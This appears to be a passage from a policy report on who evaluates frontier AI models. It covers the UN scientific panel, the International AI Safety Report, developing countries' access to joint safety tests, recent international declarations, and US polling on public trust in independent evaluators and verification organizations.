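Researchers from countries with little testing infrastructure can also gain recognition by joining an international panel. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to write an annual report on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Secretary-General António Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed the candidates. Guterres then recommended a list, which the General Assembly voted on as a whole.

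Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI serve for three years in a personal capacity. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the list of proposed members as balanced by region and gender. The African members include experts from Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda, none of which has an institute in the testing network. Germany and the United States have two members each.

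In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. LexisNexis (2026) reported that Russia, China and most American allies voted in favour.

The United States objected to the panel itself, which its representative called a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a large state-owned bank. This was an ordinary conflict-of-interest complaint, but a single vote on all 40 names was poorly suited to settling it, because a government that doubted one member had to accept that person, abstain or reject everyone.

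Other governments were more concerned with how the panel would work. Britain urged the panel's members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted the panel to treat helping countries build their own capacity as a core issue. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, wanted those countries to have a fair part in shaping global AI governance.

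Governments have more say in who takes part in the International AI Safety Report, a separate research review that Bengio chairs. Thirty countries, including China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the first edition, published in January 2025, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. The panel advised, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its contents.

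Both panels have a much wider membership than the joint tests, but they review existing research and don't test models. If a Ugandan member of the UN panel thinks researchers have neglected some danger, she can argue for mentioning it in the annual report. But she gets no access to an unreleased model to find out whether the danger is real, and the panel can only summarise tests other people have chosen to run.

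### Chinese and Indian evaluators

Chinese and Indian experts advised on Bengio's report, but neither country had an institute in any of the joint tests. Australia still ran tests in Mandarin for the second round, and the network added Hindi for the third. The participating institutes supplied fluent speakers of each language. But with no Indian institute taking part, no Indian official could propose tasks about dangers that matter in India, as Kenya's staff did with fraud.

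China has evaluators too, such as the state academy that Z.ai listed for its GLM-4.6 model. No American developer in the same comparison listed a Chinese evaluator, probably more because of national security than doubts about competence. The US government seems very unlikely to let a Chinese state body examine an unreleased American model.

India's absence is harder to explain because it has no comparable rivalry with the United States. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, has urged developing countries to make sure others don't push their concerns aside and to share the AI tools they develop, according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’*. If Indian researchers built and shared a reliable judge for Hindi and Telugu, the network could use it for scoring whether or not India joined.

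### Which countries have called for independent evaluation

On September 21, 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with "qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks", but doesn't define "qualified".

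The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Most of the countries were European, but they also included Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. India and the Latin American countries didn't sign at the launch. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were also missing, and that the statement isn't binding. The day after the launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Support later grew to nearly 30 countries, according to Finland's foreign ministry.

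The signatories also want countries in all regions to have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". Kenya, for example, would have access to trusted evaluation if it had the means to test models itself, but also if it only received a copy of a report from London or Singapore. Only the first would let it investigate a danger that the British and Singaporean testers hadn't considered.

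In November, nine governments and nine companies signed a second text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). This time the signatories included Britain, France and Japan, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Sierra Leone was the only African signatory. The signatories agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, leaving out anything sensitive, and to create a public collection that could include benchmarks and red-teaming methods. A small institute could use that collection without being invited to a joint test.

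The promise on access is weaker, because developers agreed to support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators" only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under existing practices, developers choose their own evaluators, so a developer could keep the promise without working with an evaluator from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Adan and colleagues cite research by Anka Reuel and others which found that people from poorer regions are underrepresented in evaluations of AI's effects on society.

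### More money or more control

If the main obstacle is a lack of resources, donors can remove it by paying for computers, staff and training. There is plenty of evidence of a shortage. Adan and colleagues cite a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need. All twelve African projects relied on grants, credits or other temporary arrangements. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no dedicated computing power on the public record.

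Adan and colleagues think the larger problem is control, and that more resources on the same terms would not fix it. The Barcelona study supports this view. It ran on a single consumer graphics card, so the African hospitals could have taken part in the analysis without expensive equipment. They lacked expertise, institutional support and a role in designing the study. More money could have paid for the expertise and support, but the researchers in Spain would still have had to let the hospitals help design the study.

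Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body of its kind and led all three joint tests. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Even with money and skilled staff, the institute cannot test new models without access to them.

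British ministers lobbied against the change and won back early access the following month. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, admitted that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long such an arrangement would last, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Kenya would have much less influence in Washington if it faced the same problem.

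Whether a shortage of resources or of access matters more seems to depend on the model. Anyone can download an open model or buy access to a released one, so an institute testing those mostly needs money and trained people. Sunbird shows how much a team can do with a small grant when it controls its own model. Testing an unreleased frontier model requires permission, however much computing power an institute has. Adan and colleagues' case for control is therefore strongest for the tests that could influence a release, which are also the tests African evaluators are least able to run.

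The recommended changes to the joint tests need little new money. Each participant should lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and should get direct access to the models. It should also be able to publish separately and keep the datasets it helped to build. The organisers should check automated judges in every language the tests use. Under these changes, Kenya could lead the whole fraud category next time and run the tests itself.

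Some institutes may not want to lead a category because it takes staff away from other work, and Canada may have been content to provide language expertise. The network could offer the role to every member and publish which ones accepted. Outsiders would then know whether an institute had declined to run models or had never had the chance, which they can't learn from the current records.

Institutes would still need money even if the network adopted all of this. An institute with the right to repeat a test with each model release needs staff and computing power each time, and a grant for one project won't cover that. Adan and colleagues therefore also want several years of funding for permanent African institutions, and renewable access to models.

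## Surveys of whom the public and professionals trust

Finland, Norway and the other signatories of September's joint statement want every region to have access to "trusted evaluation". US pollsters have asked the public whom it would trust to keep AI safe, but mostly about broad groups such as "independent experts" rather than actual evaluators.

### Support for outside checks

In a national poll, 86% of American adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, and 9% opposed it, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The university ran the poll with its schools of computing and business and released it on September 30. Because the question mentioned slower development, the result is stronger evidence of public support than agreement with the principle alone would be.

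Public support for independent review was already high before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21. Eight days earlier, the survey company Verasight had published a poll of 1,690 adults with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety-test results.

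The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, surveys Californians about AI. In spring 2026, about three in four said the government should require testing of advanced models, Jefferson Public Radio reported. In the previous year's survey of 1,601 adults, most wanted the government to make AI companies test their most advanced systems and explain in detail how they would prevent harm (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They also wanted civil society, industry, government and universities to develop safety guardrails together.

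These polls asked about different things, and only Verasight's clearly asked about having outsiders examine a model. If a developer tested its own model against a standard written by outside scientists, that could satisfy people who told Quinnipiac they wanted independent standards and people who told Carnegie they wanted mandatory testing, but it wouldn't be the independent review Verasight asked about. Even a supporter of independent review might not accept a reviewer that the developer had chosen and paid, as Anthropic did with Accenture.

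### Whom Americans trust

For *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), Fathom asked more directly how much people trusted various groups to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails. Pollsters conducted 2,036 interviews nationwide between August 28 and September 4, 2025, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points.

| Group | Trust a lot or some | Trust a lot | Don't trust at all |
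|---|---|---|---|
| Independent subject matter experts, including some from public interest groups | 56% | 22% | 11% |
| Independent organizations | 54% | 18% | 11% |
| Nonprofit organizations | 51% | 16% | 13% |
| Technology companies developing AI | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| State government agencies | 44% | 14% | 21% |
| Federal government agencies | 42% | 14% | 24% |

Fathom concluded that Americans trust independent experts "far more than government or industry". That is fair for government but exaggerated for industry, since the experts led technology companies by only six points. The companies attracted nearly as much strong trust as the experts, but almost twice as much outright distrust. Among Republicans, 56% trusted the experts and 55% trusted the companies, so the experts' overall lead came from Democrats and independents.

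The report's summary also understates trust in the federal government, giving it as 35%. The detailed results show that this figure was for elected officials in Washington. Federal agencies, which would be more likely to designate or employ evaluators, got 42%.

Fathom has an interest in these results. It sponsored SB 813, California's law on independent verification organizations (IVOs). It also supported a Virginia law ordering a study of IVOs (Fathom, 2026). Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations. Its interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, and it published enough of them for readers to see where its summary overstates the results.

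Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or none. Fathom's figure was 50%, but Fathom asked about the companies' ability to ensure proper guardrails, not about the people who run them. Someone may dislike a chief executive and still think that the company's engineers know how to make a model safe. The two figures therefore don't show that trust in the industry halved within a year, although the incidents of July 2026 could well have damaged it. To find out how much opinion changed, a pollster would have to repeat Fathom's question.

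Trust in the government also varies with the wording of the question. Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026) found that in December 2025, 36% of 1,800 registered voters trusted the Trump administration a great deal or a fair amount to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, while 55% had little or no trust. The project campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Naming the president probably prompted some people to answer as supporters or opponents, although Fathom found a partisan gap even when it asked about "federal government agencies", which 50% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats trusted.

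People can also hold an organisation responsible for safety without trusting it. In a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, 54% wanted the technology industry to have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI and 51% wanted the federal government to, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). The difference is within the three-point margin of error. Some voters who chose the industry may have wanted it to regulate itself, while others may have meant that companies should fix the problems they cause.

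Distrust of both industry and government helps the case for IVOs politically. When the legislature passed SB 813, the office of Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, noted in *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that two-thirds of Americans had little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively, and that nearly six in ten lacked confidence in companies to use it responsibly. Neither figure shows that people would trust an IVO. Under SB 813, a state agency decides which organisations qualify, and only 44% of Fathom's respondents trusted state agencies, so the state's approval might make an evaluator more credible to some people and less so to others.

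### Who counts as an independent expert

A pollster who asks about "independent experts" leaves respondents to imagine who those experts are. One person may picture a university professor, another a consumer campaigner and a third a former OpenAI employee who now works at METR. All three could say they trust independent experts and then disagree about every actual candidate.

Voters in Fathom's August 2025 focus groups in Ohio and California had different ideas about whom to trust. One independent voter from Ohio wanted an "independent company that is looking out for our best interest". A Democrat from California suggested a bipartisan committee and thought developers should build AI under government rules. A Republican from Ohio listed governments, regulators, technology companies and researchers. A company paid by developers might satisfy the first voter if it seemed to be on the public's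 side, but it would not be the bipartisan committee that the second voter suggested.

In the table, "independent organizations", with no mention of expertise, got 54%, only two points less than "independent subject matter experts". Independence may therefore have mattered more to respondents than expertise. But nearly any independent organisation that works on AI guardrails could be expected to employ experts, so respondents may have assumed expertise in both cases. Fathom didn't ask about experts employed by AI companies, which would have helped to separate the effect of independence from that of expertise.

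The same problem affects Fathom's most quoted result, that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs and 17% a negative one. Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* defines an IVO as an "independent, expert-led organization" that verifies whether AI systems meet safety and accountability criteria. If respondents read a similar description, they were judging an organisation that was independent and expert by definition, whereas it is hard to tell whether a real applicant is either. Someone with a positive impression of IVOs in general could still object to one that earned 60% of its income from a single developer.

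When it announced a later survey in *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails*, Fathom acknowledged that standard polling "tends to surface easy agreement on abstract principles". Its own guardrail questions are a good example, because all 17 guardrails it tested in 2025 won majority support, including a universal basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI.

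None of these polls randomly varied an evaluator's employer or funding, so they can't show how much either affects trust. Researchers could describe the same safety test to everyone, but tell half that an unpaid nonprofit ran it and the other half that a consulting firm paid by the developer did. With 1,000 people in each half, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of six or seven points. Other versions could compare an evaluator who has a doctorate with a self-taught one who has found 40 serious flaws. The results would show which facts about an evaluator change people's minds, and might help evaluators decide what to put at the top of a report.

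### What people in the field want

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people who carried out algorithmic audits or did closely related work, and interviewed ten leaders in the field. The researchers recommended independent audits against clearly defined standards, and a formal system for evaluating and possibly accrediting auditors. They also wanted auditors to directly involve the people an AI system is most likely to harm.

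That survey predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what people who test frontier models think now. But its main requests are still common, and researchers continue to propose standards and ways to certify evaluators. There has been less progress on involving affected people, at least in California, where lawmakers dropped the commission with seats for workers and civil society.

In a newer study, Alaina Smith, Jasmine McKenzie and Maurice Jones of Virginia State University ran a survey for Virginia's technology commission. The state's General Assembly had told the commission to report by November 1, 2026 on whether Virginia should create a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and, if so, whether licensing them would be feasible. Kalkar and colleagues report that respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification, and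 found IVOs useful mainly for high-risk uses of AI, where harm could be "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight was too weak.

They also thought that combining IVOs with other mechanisms would catch real harms at least as well as using IVOs alone. A test before release might miss a fault that appears only when a hospital connects the model to its own records, but a system for collecting doctors' complaints could catch it. Even an evaluator with excellent technical skills is limited if they see only what a developer chooses to show, which Smith, McKenzie and Jones call "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

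Kalkar and colleagues don't report how many people answered the Virginia survey or what their jobs were, so the ranking shouldn't count as the settled view of the profession. Their co-author Gabriella Waters also directs the university centre that produced the study, according to Virginia State University's *Center for Responsible AI (CRAI)*.

The surveys are weak evidence that professionals care most about expertise and the public cares most about independence, because the Virginia respondents rated conditions for credible verification, while Fathom's respondents rated types of organisation. The public also cares about expertise. Participants in Fathom's focus groups worried that government regulators didn't know enough about AI, and one Californian said that "our legislators aren't AI experts".

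If the difference is real, it could reflect what each group is able to judge. People who run evaluations have probably seen a badly designed test fail, and know how much depends on skill. Most of the public can't judge a test's design, but they can understand that a company paid for it.

### What a survey can show

Surveys can measure how much people trust an evaluator, but not whether the evaluator deserves that trust. A survey of investors in 2006 would probably have found high confidence in AAA ratings, many of which proved worthless two years later. Conversely, most Americans have probably never heard of METR, so low trust in it would be weak evidence that its work is poor.

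The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat gives some support to the public's suspicion of company-friendly reviewers, but only because engineers went back and measured the pollution from the chimneys. Asking the public whether it trusted the auditors couldn't have replaced those measurements.

Opinion surveys are more useful for deciding what evaluators should look for and how much delay is acceptable, because those choices depend partly on values. Quinnipiac found that 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. An evaluator asking for 20 working days instead of four could reasonably cite those figures.

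The public also worries about risks that developers don't usually ask outsiders to test. In Fathom's survey, 76% supported guardrails to stop users from developing an unhealthy emotional bond with an AI tool, and 67% supported national security measures. Yet only one of OpenAI's nine outside evaluators for GPT-5 covered psychosocial harms. Respondents could support both kinds of measure, and the survey doesn't show which risk is greater, but it suggests that many people would want evaluators to look at both.

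All of these polls surveyed Americans, who may be unusual. Fathom cites a Pew Research Center study of 25 countries in which Americans were among the people most concerned about AI. American doubts about federal agencies are also weak evidence of whether Kenyans would trust their own government's AI Safety Institute or prefer a report from Singapore or London. A Kenyan pollster could learn more by asking about those options by name than by asking about "independent experts".
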